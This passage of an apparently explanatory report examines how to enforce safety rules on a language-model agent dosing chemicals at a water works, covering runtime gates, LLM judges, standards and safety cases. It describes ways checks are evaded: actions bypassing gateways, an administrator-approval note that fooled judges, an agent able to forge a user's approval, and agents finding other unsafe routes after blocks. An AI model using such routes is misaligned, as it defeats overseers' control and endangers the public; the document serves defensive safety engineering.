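Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, examines which rules a gate can enforce when an agent's actions take effect at once and cannot be undone. The gate decides on each action before it happens and must never interfere with an agent that follows the rule. It can enforce a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise every permitted history. A rule that every payment must later be confirmed fails this test. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that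 would have confirmed. Letting the gate substitute a different action doesn't help. The usual remedy is to require confirmation before payment, which is a safety property.

Two of the theorem's assumptions matter in a plant. The gate must receive correct factual inputs, such as the current flow. Blocking a command must also be a safe default, which is reasonable for an email but not for a pump. If the flow drops and the gateway wrongly blocks a cut in the dose, the tank can exceed the limit, just as it would if the agent crashed. Ray notes that the theorem does not account for the side effects of blocking.

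He also examines whether a program can tell in advance if a set of rules could ever block anything. Such a check would reveal a rule that a typo had made useless. No program can do this in every case if the rules may use two counters that rise and fall without bound and can be tested for zero. A program can always do it for a restricted language whose totals only rise, though it may take a long time. That language can express a daily cap on the chemical, so it may be enough for a plant.

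### From a sentence to a rule

The simplest rule is an allow list. The gateway passes calls to `set_dose` and `read_log` and refuses calls to every other tool. The rule doesn't use readings from the plant, so a wrong flow reading cannot affect it, but it does not limit the dose.

A condition on a single action does. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such conditions. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. A rule for the works could read:

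```
rule @limit_dose
trigger set_dose
check !within_limit
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule refers a dose to a person for review unless it is within the limit. A programmer still has to write `within_limit` as ordinary code that reads the meter. The other responses are to stop the agent, run a prepared action, or have a language model examine the situation again. That last response makes the constraint depend once more on a model's judgement.

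The wording of the rule for sending a dose to a person matters when the flow meter gives no reading. If the software treats any comparison it cannot evaluate as false, a rule that refers doses "not within the limit" will send the dose to a person, while one that refers doses "over the limit" will let it through.

Some rules concern the order of actions. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system called Agent-C for these. In its notation, the works could require a label check before the pump starts on a drum:

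```
Before(start_pump(drum=d1), True,
       f:check_label(drum=d2),
       d1 == d2 && output(f) == "correct")
```

Agent-C keeps a history of tool calls and their results and translates its rules into logic. A solver then checks whether the history could still satisfy the rules after the proposed call. If not, the model must produce a different call. Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows will keep the history consistent with the rules. The guarantee is weaker for rules about what the agent must do later, as Schneider's result suggests. If a rule requires the agent to close a valve after opening it, the agent may still stop with the valve open, and Agent-C can then only mark the run as ending in error.

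#### Translating "never exceed the limit"

The sentence in the agent's prompt is about the water, but the gateway only controls commands. There are several ways to bridge that gap.

| Rule for the gateway | What it has to know | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The dose is at most 100 | The request | At a flow of 4, it permits a concentration of 25 |
| The dose is at most 10 times the flow | The flow now | The flow may drop before the next command |
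| The concentration stays within 10 for the next 15 minutes, even if the flow drops to 4 | The concentration, the tank's volume and the lowest flow | It refuses doses that would have been harmless |

For the last version, the gateway calculates the concentration after 15 minutes at the lowest flow. With a starting concentration $c_0$ and a dose $u$, the rule is

$$\frac{u}{4} + \left(c_0 - \frac{u}{4}\right)e^{-0.6} \leq 10$$

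When the concentration is 5, the gateway permits up to 64 grams a minute, so the usual dose of 50 passes. But if the flow is 20, the agent needs 100 grams a minute to hold the concentration at its target of 5. The gateway refuses that dose because the flow might drop, and the concentration settles at about 3.6. The works could reduce this shortfall by checking the dose every minute instead of every 15 minutes.

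All three versions omit some of the sentence's meaning. A person who reads "never exceed the limit" would also apply it to a second dosing line installed next year, or to a drum of double-strength chemical. The formal rule covers only the tool, unit and tank that the programmer had in mind.

#### Rules written by a language model

A plant with hundreds of written procedures may want a model to translate them into rules that a checker can enforce, but the evidence on this is mixed. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which models preserved the meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language. They warn that such translations are often grammatical but wrong, so a checker would accept them and reliably enforce the wrong rule.

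Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 to write rules for robot tasks. When these rules flagged an action as hazardous, they were right 95.6% of the time, but they found only 71% of the hazards. In a test of autonomous driving, the generated rules prevented violations of traffic law in five of eight scenarios. Kamath and colleagues had a better result with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, its rules for a shop performed exactly as well as the handwritten ones. However, the shop's policy was short and explicit, unlike many plant procedures.

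The works can test the rules, whoever writes them, with commands that the gateway must refuse, such as 150, 500 and 833 grams at a flow of 10. These tests would catch a misplaced decimal point, but not a hazard that the rule's author never considered.

### What the tests found

Kamath and colleagues compared several checks on simulated customer service tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. The agent used the open model Qwen3-32B. One check, DynaGuard, is a second language model that reads the policy and judges each call. In the table, a task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules.

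| Check | Shop: runs with a violation | Shop: tasks completed | Airline: runs with a violation | Airline: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 25.5% | 64.7% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 22.9% | 9.6% | 30.6% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 15.9% | 37.4% | 20.7% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 0% | 53.3% | 0% | 35.8% |

Agent-C's theorem predicts its zeros, so the completion rates are more informative. The agent finished more tasks within the rules with the formal checks than without any checks, while the judge model reduced the number of completed tasks in the shop by more than half. Agent-C's own developers made the comparison and wrote the AgentSpec rules, but AgentSpec still had a slightly higher completion rate for the airline.

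The study doesn't report how often a check refused a permissible call. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, task completion in the shop rose from 76.5% to 80.5% under Agent-C, so wrongful refusals can't have prevented more tasks than the check helped complete. The difference was much larger with users who tried to get the agent to break the rules. In 17 such scenarios for the shop, the unchecked Claude agent broke the rules in 76% of runs and completed the harmful task in 29%. Under Agent-C, both figures were zero.

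In Wang and colleagues' own tests of AgentSpec, which covered other kinds of work, their rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions, all hazardous actions in ten categories of robot task, and all violations of traffic law by simulated vehicles. The checks took milliseconds. Agent-C is slower, averaging 480 seconds for a customer-service task against 333 without a check, but the delay would probably be acceptable for an agent that acts every 15 minutes.

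None of these tests involved a process that keeps changing while the agent does nothing. Agent-C explicitly assumes that no other process changes the state it consults, but in a waterworks the flow changes whenever someone opens a tap.

### Actions that do not reach the check

A check applies only to the actions that pass through it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) list 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect, including tool calls over a network, programs that the agent starts, and work it delegates to other agents. They worked out which of these paths the check covers in each of eight designs, which differ in where the check sits and what else the installation blocks.

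| Where the check sits | Paths checked | Blocked by other means | Depends on the installation | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| At a gateway for networked tools | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same, with direct network connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tools also routed through the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Inside the agent's software (three designs) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
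| In the core of the operating system | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Five of the paths bypass every design except the one in the operating system, so combining the other designs does not cover them. Most of the deployed products in the classification use the designs with narrower coverage. Despite its wide coverage, a check in the operating system can detect which file or network address an action touches, but not which tool the agent called or why.

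Toyoda and colleagues tested part of this by replaying a fixed list of 15 actions, without a language model, on real agent software with real checks, while a separate sensor recorded what happened on the computer. The checks inside the agent's software covered the seven actions that were tool calls and none of the other eight. The check in the operating system covered only seven actions in practice, because the product did not monitor every point it could have. The check missed all of the tool calls and one network action.

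The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table is based on analysis. "Checked" means only that an action went through the check, not that the decision was right.

The most useful result for the water works is that blocking direct network connections worked, as the separate sensor confirmed. The works needs every command to the PLC to pass through the gateway. It can achieve this by controlling the network instead of the agent's software, so it does not need to see everything the agent does on its own computer. The engineers then have to confirm that no other computer the agent can reach has a route to the PLC that bypasses the gateway. Toyoda and colleagues also start each run with an action that the check must refuse, and continue only if it does. The works could do the same every morning, using a test command that the PLC would ignore if it got through.

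### Permitted steps in an unsafe task

Suppose the works has two dosing pumps, and the rule limits each command to 100 grams a minute at the normal flow. The agent sets each pump to 60 grams a minute. The rule permits each command, but together they bring the tank to 12 grams per cubic metre, so the rule should have limited the pumps' combined rate.

That mistake is easy to correct once somebody notices it. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. An agent that plans medical evacuations requests protected medical status for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. Each step is permissible on its own, but the free text of the cargo list mentions ammunition, which a protected aircraft may not carry. A monitor can refuse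 the last step only if it tracks the aircraft's status and position and checks the text of the cargo list.

The researchers' system checks place, time and text separately and combines the results. It tries each command on a copy of its model of the world and carries the command out only if the resulting state is permissible. In simulations with all three checks, no attack succeeded and the researchers saw no wrongful refusals. With only one or two of the checks, a substantial share of attacks succeeded. About four in five of the refused episodes still reached a permissible outcome.

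Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a check blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But in most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. This is a single study, and Agent-C's completion rates on similar tasks were far higher.

Ray's experiments also suggest that blocking changes what an agent does next. He ran 389 tasks containing planted instructions, with and without a judge model as a gate. With one judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five only with it. With another judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Testing a check on recorded commands would miss this effect because a recording can't respond to a refusal, so a plant has to test the check with a live agent and a simulated tank.

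### Where the facts come from

The gateway caught the dose of 150 only because it took the flow from the meter and not from the agent's request. An agent can also influence the facts a check relies on in less obvious ways. For their tests, Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records the user's approval in Agent-C's history, and some rules require this record before the agent may proceed. But the agent itself calls the tool, so it could satisfy these rules by recording an approval the user never gave. The approval requirement is therefore a stated constraint, even though it is inside a formally verified system. It would no longer be one if the user's own screen wrote the record.

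The label check has the same problem. The rule adds protection if `check_label` returns an instrument reading, but if it returns whatever the agent types, the rule only ensures that the agent types something before it starts the pump. For this reason, Kekatos and colleagues place their monitor's input on a trusted path between the planner and the tools, and they list forged evidence among the conditions under which their assurance fails.

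An instrument can give a wrong reading even if no one has tampered with it. If the flow meter changes units, the gateway passes the 833-gram dose, as the barrier filter did, so the gateway also needs a second flow measurement.

### A second model as the checker

Ordinary code can't judge whether a maintenance note looks forged or a cargo list mentions ammunition, so developers often use a second language model as a judge. Its value depends on how often it is wrong and whether it is wrong in the same cases as the agent.

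Ray tested 23 judge models on 132 short texts, 35 of them goals planted by an attacker. Setting a judge's threshold to miss fewer attacks makes the judge block more legitimate requests. One of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the attacks at a strict setting but blocked 78% of the legitimate requests. Ray also calculated thresholds meant to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%. For every judge, the only threshold that met this target blocked everything.

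The small sample explains much of that result, since each calculation used only 17 or 18 attacks. Under the standard formula for this method, 18 attacks cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 19, or 5.3%, even if the judge catches all of them. Limiting the chance of a missed violation to 10% over a day of 96 commands would require a miss rate of about 0.1% per command, and at least 959 example violations to set the threshold. The guarantee also requires the examples to resemble the violations that occur in operation.

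With a live agent, a stricter judge reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% of 949 runs, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient judge blocked 12% of calls and hardly affected completion, but attacks still succeeded in 3.2% of runs, which was not clearly better than having no judge.

#### How far the errors coincide

Adding a second judge may improve detection only slightly, or not at all. Suppose each judge misses 10% of violations, and the gateway blocks a command if either objects. Both miss 1% of violations if their errors are independent, but 10% if they make the same errors. Ray shows that the separate error rates alone can't narrow this range. The second judge may also wrongly block commands that the first would allow.

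In one of his experiments, he added the same short note, claiming an administrator's approval, to the text that the judges saw. The note raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points in eight of 11 judges. An attacker who finds such a note may therefore defeat several judges at once, even if they come from different developers.

Shared information can cause the same problem. Ray proves that no combination of judges can beat the best possible decision based on the information they all receive. If the judge receives only the agent's prompt, which gives the flow as 30, a dose of 150 looks right to the judge as well. If the judge also has the meter reading, it can do better, but a program that divides 150 by 10 is simpler.

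Information about where an instruction came from also helps. One test used 123 pairs of calls that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted data. The smallest judge could not tell the two apart, a 3-billion-parameter judge ranked 56% of pairs correctly, and a 7-billion-parameter judge ranked 97% correctly.

These experiments do not measure how often a judge misses the agent's own errors, but Ghanem's ratio would. The works could estimate it in simulation by giving the agent stale notes, misread units and stuck sensors, and collecting the overdoses it orders. They could then compare how many of those the judge misses with how many it misses when a tester types in 150.

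## Who must verify a constraint, and by what methods

A supplier that runs such a simulation on its own product has an interest in the result. The water works could hire an outsider to run it instead. This would make the figures more trustworthy, but it would not make the rule any more independent of the agent.

Suppose an auditor with no ties to the supplier confirms that "never exceed the limit" is in the prompt, runs hundreds of trials through the real dosing tool and signs a certificate. The next day the agent reads a flow of 30 in a maintenance note and orders 150 grams, just as it would have without the certificate. By the earlier formula, the rule's real PFD is $c + (1-c)p$, where $c$ is the share of overdose-causing failures that also disable the rule and $p$ is its PFD in all other cases. An audit can measure $p$, and a very good one might estimate $c$, but measuring them doesn't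 reduce them. If half of the failures disable the rule, the real PFD is 0.55 when $p$ is 0.1 and still 0.505 when $p$ is 0.01.

A safeguard can also be independent of the agent without anyone independent having checked it.

| | Only its builders have checked it | An outsider has checked it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule in the agent's prompt | The supplier claims a failure rate, and a wrong flow defeats the rule | The failure rate is better known, and a wrong flow still defeats the rule |
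| The SIS | It works without the agent, but the threshold may be set to 90 instead of 9 | It works without the agent, and a second person has compared the threshold with the limit |

### Who may assess a safety system

Safety standards distinguish several kinds of checking. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), guidance from a British industry group, explains them, and they are easy to apply to the SIS at the water works:

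- Verification confirms that one step of the work produced what it should. A colleague compares the wiring diagram with the specification.
- Validation shows that the installed system meets its specification. Staff feed the SIS a reading of 9 and time the valve.
- An audit establishes whether people followed the procedures.
- An assessment judges whether the system reduces the risk as much as it needs to, and whether the specification was right in the first place.

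If a chemist misread a table and set the limit at 9 when the safe limit is really 6, the SIS with its threshold of 9 can still pass verification, validation and audit. Only an assessment is meant to question the 9. The 61508 Association writes that specification errors caused almost half of serious hazardous incidents in the past, so questioning the specified limit is an important part of an assessment.

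The assessor should be someone who did not do the work. IET's *Competency framework for independent safety assessors* describes independent safety assessment as a judgement separate from anyone who designs, develops or operates the system. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, ties the degree of separation to the safety integrity level. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* sets out the minimum:

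| Level | Who may assess |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | An independent person |
| SIL 2 | An independent person, but preferably an independent department |
| SIL 3 | An independent department, but preferably an independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | Only an independent organisation |

According to the automation company Omron, an independent organisation can be part of the same company as the developers if its management and resources are separate from theirs. Some companies are so small that they have to hire even the independent person from outside, and a water utility with one IT person is probably among them.

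IEC 61511, the version for the process industries, is less strict. Nunns writes in *The art of assessing functional safety through the supply chain* that it does not tie the assessors' independence to the SIL or to the consequences of failure. For a new system, it requires at least one senior, competent person from outside the design team. The assessment plan must state how independent the assessors are, and the plant owner remains responsible for having the assessment done.

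The company under assessment usually pays the assessor, which complicates their independence. Intertek (2026) offers its services as the independent organisation for SIL 3 and above. Yokogawa makes safety systems and also sells assessments of systems of any brand. Nunns, who works for another manufacturer, ABB, recommends a written code of conduct under which assessors give advice only if it can't compromise their independence.

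#### What an assessor would ask about the agent

An assessment is also fairly short. Lundteigen's university text *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* estimates that one or two people prepare for a few days, then spend one or two days on site spot-checking the main documents and interviewing staff. An assessment like this is a reasonable way to find a missing test record but a poor way to find out how a language model responds to a misleading note.

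If the works treated the agent's rule as a protection layer, the assessor would have to judge the rule too, because the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 includes "other protection layers" in its definition of an assessment. The assessor would then want to know how the agent fails. IEC 61508 classes a component as type A if its failure modes are all well known, its behaviour after a failure is predictable, and there is enough failure data for it. Everything else is type B, including a language model, which meets none of these conditions.

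For type B components, the standard limits the SIL a plant may claim based on the safe failure fraction, roughly the share of failures that are harmless or detected in time. If that share is below 60%, the plant may not use the component at any SIL without a backup. Nobody knows the figure for the agent, but an overdose that looks correct to the agent is neither harmless nor detected. A second copy of the agent would be a poor backup because it would read the same note.

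The standard offers another route for equipment with a long operating record. Lundteigen cites the certification company exida, which suggests 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications. One agent would take about 3,400 years to accumulate those hours and a thousand identical agents would take 3.4 years, but a software upgrade can invalidate the data. A supplier that replaces its model every three months would need nearly 14,000 agents in comparable plants to reach 30 million hours before the next version.

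### AI in the functional safety standards

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 were written for equipment that people specify and then build, but a trained model gets most of its behaviour from data. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), tries to connect functional safety with AI. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some forbid it. As a technical report, it describes methods but sets no requirements.

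The report covers three uses of AI. A plant can use AI within a safety function, for instance by having a neural network decide when to close the dosing line. It can use conventional safety functions to guard equipment that an AI controls, as the SIS does for the agent's equipment. Engineers can also use AI to design a safety function, as when a language model writes the gateway's rules.

The report sorts AI by how close it is to the safety function, to show how much scrutiny each case needs. The levels below follow the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024), which adopted the identical text as a national standard, and the examples apply them to the water works.

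| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can decide automatically | A neural network that closes the dosing line |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't decide automatically | A model that diagnoses a fouled SIS sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model that writes the SIS software |
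| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A model that suggests test cases to the engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An agent whose mistakes make the SIS act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough segregation and control of its behaviour that it has no effect on it | An agent on a separate network that answers questions about bills |

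The report also sorts the technology itself into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, neither the standards nor any known additional methods are enough. One system may contain technology from several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the deep learning model is more likely to be Class II or III.

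Existing safety concepts apply to Class I at every usage level, and to all three classes at Level D. According to the report, no known set of properties and methods would reduce the risk sufficiently for Class III at Levels A1 to C.

#### Where the dosing agent belongs

The dosing agent fits Level C. The report's example of that level is an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system, and each overdose the agent orders is a demand on the SIS. The report doesn't classify language models by name, but one that reads arbitrary notes belongs in Class III for now, because nobody has identified methods that would make its reading dependable. The report has no solution for some combinations of level and class, including Level C with Class III.

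The works could try to move the agent to Level D by designing the SIS on the assumption that the agent orders an overdose all the time. Harm would then occur no more often than the SIS fails, however badly the agent behaved. Separate wiring alone is not enough, since an agent that cannot touch the SIS can still trigger it more often. The target of 0.0001 a year is about $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ dangerous failures an hour, which is in the SIL 3 range. If the alarm and its operator still cut the risk tenfold, SIL 2 would do. An assessor might disagree that this amounts to Level D, since the report calls its scheme an example and does not discuss such a case.

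Counting the agent's rule as a protection layer would instead move the agent to Level A1, because the agent would become part of a safety function and make automatic decisions for it. The technology would still be Class III. If the works leaves the rule in the prompt without counting it as a protection layer, the rule stays at Level C, which includes techniques that provide extra risk reduction but whose failure "is not critical to the level of acceptable risk".

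The agent's memory is harder to classify. For Levels A1 to C, the report allows learning only during development. The model's weights don't change at the works, but the agent saves notes and reads them on later turns, so its behaviour can still drift from what the testers saw.

#### The specification that is to follow

ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, with one part each for requirements, guidance and examples. They registered the projects for Parts 1 and 2 in May 2024. The committee vote on the draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, but the catalogue entry does not give the result.

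According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. The series covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469, gives details on machine learning and considers how security threats can affect safety. According to the summary of Part 1 in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, plants are to use the document together with the applicable safety standards, so the works would still have to meet the independence requirements of IEC 61511. The published summaries do not mention usage levels or classes, so it is uncertain where the dosing agent would fall under the new specification.

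### Nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear rules are stricter about the safeguard itself. US regulations incorporate IEEE 603, a standard for nuclear safety systems. If a single event can both make an ordinary control system act dangerously and disable the main protection against that action, the standard requires designers to provide other channels or equipment that the event cannot disable. At the water works, the wrong maintenance note would be that event, because it causes the overdose and defeats the rule.

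Another US rule deals with reactors that fail to shut down when they should. It requires pressurised water reactors to have equipment that starts the auxiliary feedwater and trips the turbine when this happens. That equipment must be diverse from the normal shutdown system, from the sensor output to the final actuation device.

The US nuclear quality rules are less strict about who checks a design. The checker must be someone other than the original designers, but may work for the same organisation. After this check, the regulator reviews the plant's safety case.

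The rules for large aircraft do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. Catastrophic failure conditions must also be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, requires more independent checking when a software failure would have worse consequences. At its highest level, 30 of 71 objectives require independence, which for verification means that someone other than the developer does the checking. At the lowest level that has any objectives, two of 26 do.

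The aircraft guideline ARP4754 also gives designers some credit for diversity. If a catastrophe requires errors in two parts that separate teams developed independently, designers may develop both parts to the second-highest assurance level. To get this credit for the dosing agent and its rule, a designer would have to show that the two were developed independently, which is impossible when the same model provides both.

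The Boeing 737 MAX lacked independent checks in both its design and its certification. Its MCAS software, which could push the nose down automatically, relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

### What the law asks of the supplier

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants are not on this list, although EU product rules may cover some of their equipment.

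Whether the dosing agent is a safety component is debatable. The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The agent meets the second part of this definition because its failure can poison the water. But a recital, which is a non-binding guide to interpretation, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. Setting the dose is part of how the waterworks functions, so a supplier could argue that the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to the agent.

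A supplier would find that argument much harder to make if it also advertised the agent's rule as protection against overdoses. The agent would then have a claimed safety function and would also fit the first half of the definition, so a claim in a sales brochure could decide how the agent is classified.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment to the Act, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties of suppliers of high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to the uses in Annex III.

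Under Article 43 of the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems for critical infrastructure check their own quality management and technical documentation, without an outside body. An agent could therefore complete the Act's assessment procedure without anyone outside the supplier having examined it. Postponing the duties does not by itself change this, though the Act lets the Commission require outside assessment later. For a SIL 1 function at the same site, IEC 61508 already requires an assessor who did not do the work being assessed.

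Some newer measures involve outsiders, but they concern the AI developers. Illinois's SB 315 and California's registry of AI auditors both deal with outside audits. In Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match this. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls and an external auditor, but it is voluntary. An auditor might find that the developer tests its models carefully, but would not learn that the limit at this water works is 10 grams per cubic metre, or that its maintenance log contains another tank's flow.

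### What formal proof can establish

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input within a range, which no number of trials can do. Engineers can produce such proofs for small neural networks.

Suppose the works replaced its simple controller with a network of two artificial neurons. Its inputs are the metered flow $Q$ and the concentration $c$. Each neuron passes on a positive value and turns a negative one into zero. After training, the network calculates the dose as

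$$u = 5\max(0, Q) + 4\max(0, 5 - c)$$

The controller sets the dose at five times the flow and adds a little when the concentration is below 5. The engineers want to prove that the dose never exceeds ten times the flow for any flow from 4 to 20 and any concentration from 0 to 10.

Since the flow is always positive, the first neuron simply passes it on. The second leaves two cases. If the concentration is 5 or more, this neuron gives zero, and the dose is $5Q$, which is less than $10Q$. If the concentration is below 5, the neuron adds at most 20 grams a minute:

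$$u \leq 5Q + 20 \leq 10Q \quad \text{whenever } Q \geq 4$$

That completes the proof, which doesn't extend below a flow of 4. At a flow of 3 and a concentration of 0, the network's output is 35 grams, which would exceed the limit of 30. The proof also assumes that the flow meter reads correctly.

Verification programs do the same for larger networks, but each neuron that can be on or off may double the number of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) reports verifying networks built for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 such neurons, which allow up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$. The method rules out most of them without examining each one.

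These methods are far from able to verify a large language model, because it has billions of parameters and runs again for every token it produces. Researchers have certified small language classifiers as robust to the replacement of a few words, but certifying an agent with memory and tools is a much harder problem.

The other obstacle, which faster computers would not remove, is stating what the proof should show. The small network's inputs are two numbers with known ranges, whereas the agent's input is any text that can reach its prompt. No formula separates a misleading maintenance note from an accurate one. The first verification problem ISO/IEC list for AI systems is that often no specification exists in advance.

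It is much easier to prove that the gateway never passes a dose above ten times the metered flow, whatever text the model produces. That proof concerns runtime enforcement, so it would still hold if someone deleted the rule from the agent's prompt.

### What attestation can establish

A certificate for the agent covers only the version the auditor tested, so the plant's operators need to know that the supplier hasn't replaced it. Attestation can show this.

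A security chip in the agent's server computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads. The fingerprint has to include the model's weights and the standing instructions. The gateway sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number together with the fingerprint, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The gateway compares the fingerprint with the one the auditor recorded. If someone has changed the limit in the instructions from 10 to 100, the fingerprints differ, and the gateway can refuse the agent's commands.

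The fingerprint of the loaded software is the same whether the agent orders 50 grams or 150, because the wrong flow value arrives later, in a maintenance note. Adding the notes to the fingerprint would not help, because it would then change every 15 minutes and match nothing on record. Attestation also relies on the chip and its manufacturer, and it shows only what the server loaded, so it would miss changes an intruder may have made in memory since then.

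Attestation is more informative for the gateway than for the agent. An engineer who has verified the gateway's code, and knows that the gateway is running it, can predict which doses it will refuse for a given flow reading. Knowing the agent's code and weights doesn't allow a comparable prediction.

### What outside testing can establish

Outside testing gives the most direct evidence about behaviour and corrects for some of the ways a supplier's own figures can mislead. A supplier that tries 20 weak wordings of a rule may well find one that passes 29 trials by luck. That wording will very probably fail at least one of 29 new trials run by an outsider. The supplier must not know the new cases in advance, and the outsider must report every attempt, including failures.

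Independent testing doesn't solve the other problems with trials. An outside tester knows no better than the supplier how often stale notes and stuck sensors occur at this works, and the agent may recognise the outsider's test as easily as the supplier's. The works can help with both problems by providing its maintenance records and recorded plant data. The tester also needs a properly closed environment. In a July 2026 exercise run by AISI, an independent tester, the agents acted against real people and organisations.

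### A safety case for the water works

A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Each claim in the argument rests on further claims or on evidence. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text of TR 5469 mentions an assurance case, a more general form of the safety case, as one way to present the overall argument for accepting an AI system. In Britain, an operator's safety report must show a direct link between each safety instrumented system (SIS) and the hazard it protects against, according to *Discipline guidance* from HSE, the country's workplace safety regulator.

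A safety case can also hide a danger. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The independent adviser had supported their work without checking it properly.

The main claim for the water works is that overdosed water enters the mains at most once in 10,000 years. The case has four steps and assumes the works has bought the better SIS.

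| Step | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent orders at most one overdose a year | Three years without one while it only recommended doses, with the same model and prompt |
| 2 | The SIS fails at most once in 1,000 demands | Calculations, regular tests and an independent assessment |
| 3 | The alarm and its operator fail at most one time in ten | Drills on every shift |
| 4 | No common cause makes these failures coincide often enough to change the result | Separate wiring, different kinds of sensor, and no route from the agent to the safety controller |

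Together, the steps give $1 \times 0.001 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$ a year, which meets the target. An assessor could still object that three years with one model version is a long time, or that the different sensors may foul together anyway. But the works can answer these objections with better evidence or better equipment.

Suppose the works keeps the old SIS, which fails once in 100 demands, and makes up the shortfall in risk reduction by claiming that the agent's rule stops nine overdoses out of ten. The supplier provides the prompt, an outside tester's report of 29 trials without a failure, and an attestation that the tested version is the one in use. If all three are accurate, the prompt shows that the rule exists, the report shows that it worked in those trials, and the attestation shows that nobody has changed the version since.

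The case fails at step 4. The works would have to show that the rule still stops an overdose when the agent has misread the situation and is about to order one. The same model reads the same prompt to choose the dose and to apply the rule, and none of the supplier's three documents covers that connection. Without credit for the rule, the result is 0.001 a year, ten times the target. The assessor would have to reject the claim even if the tester had run 3,000 trials of the same kind.
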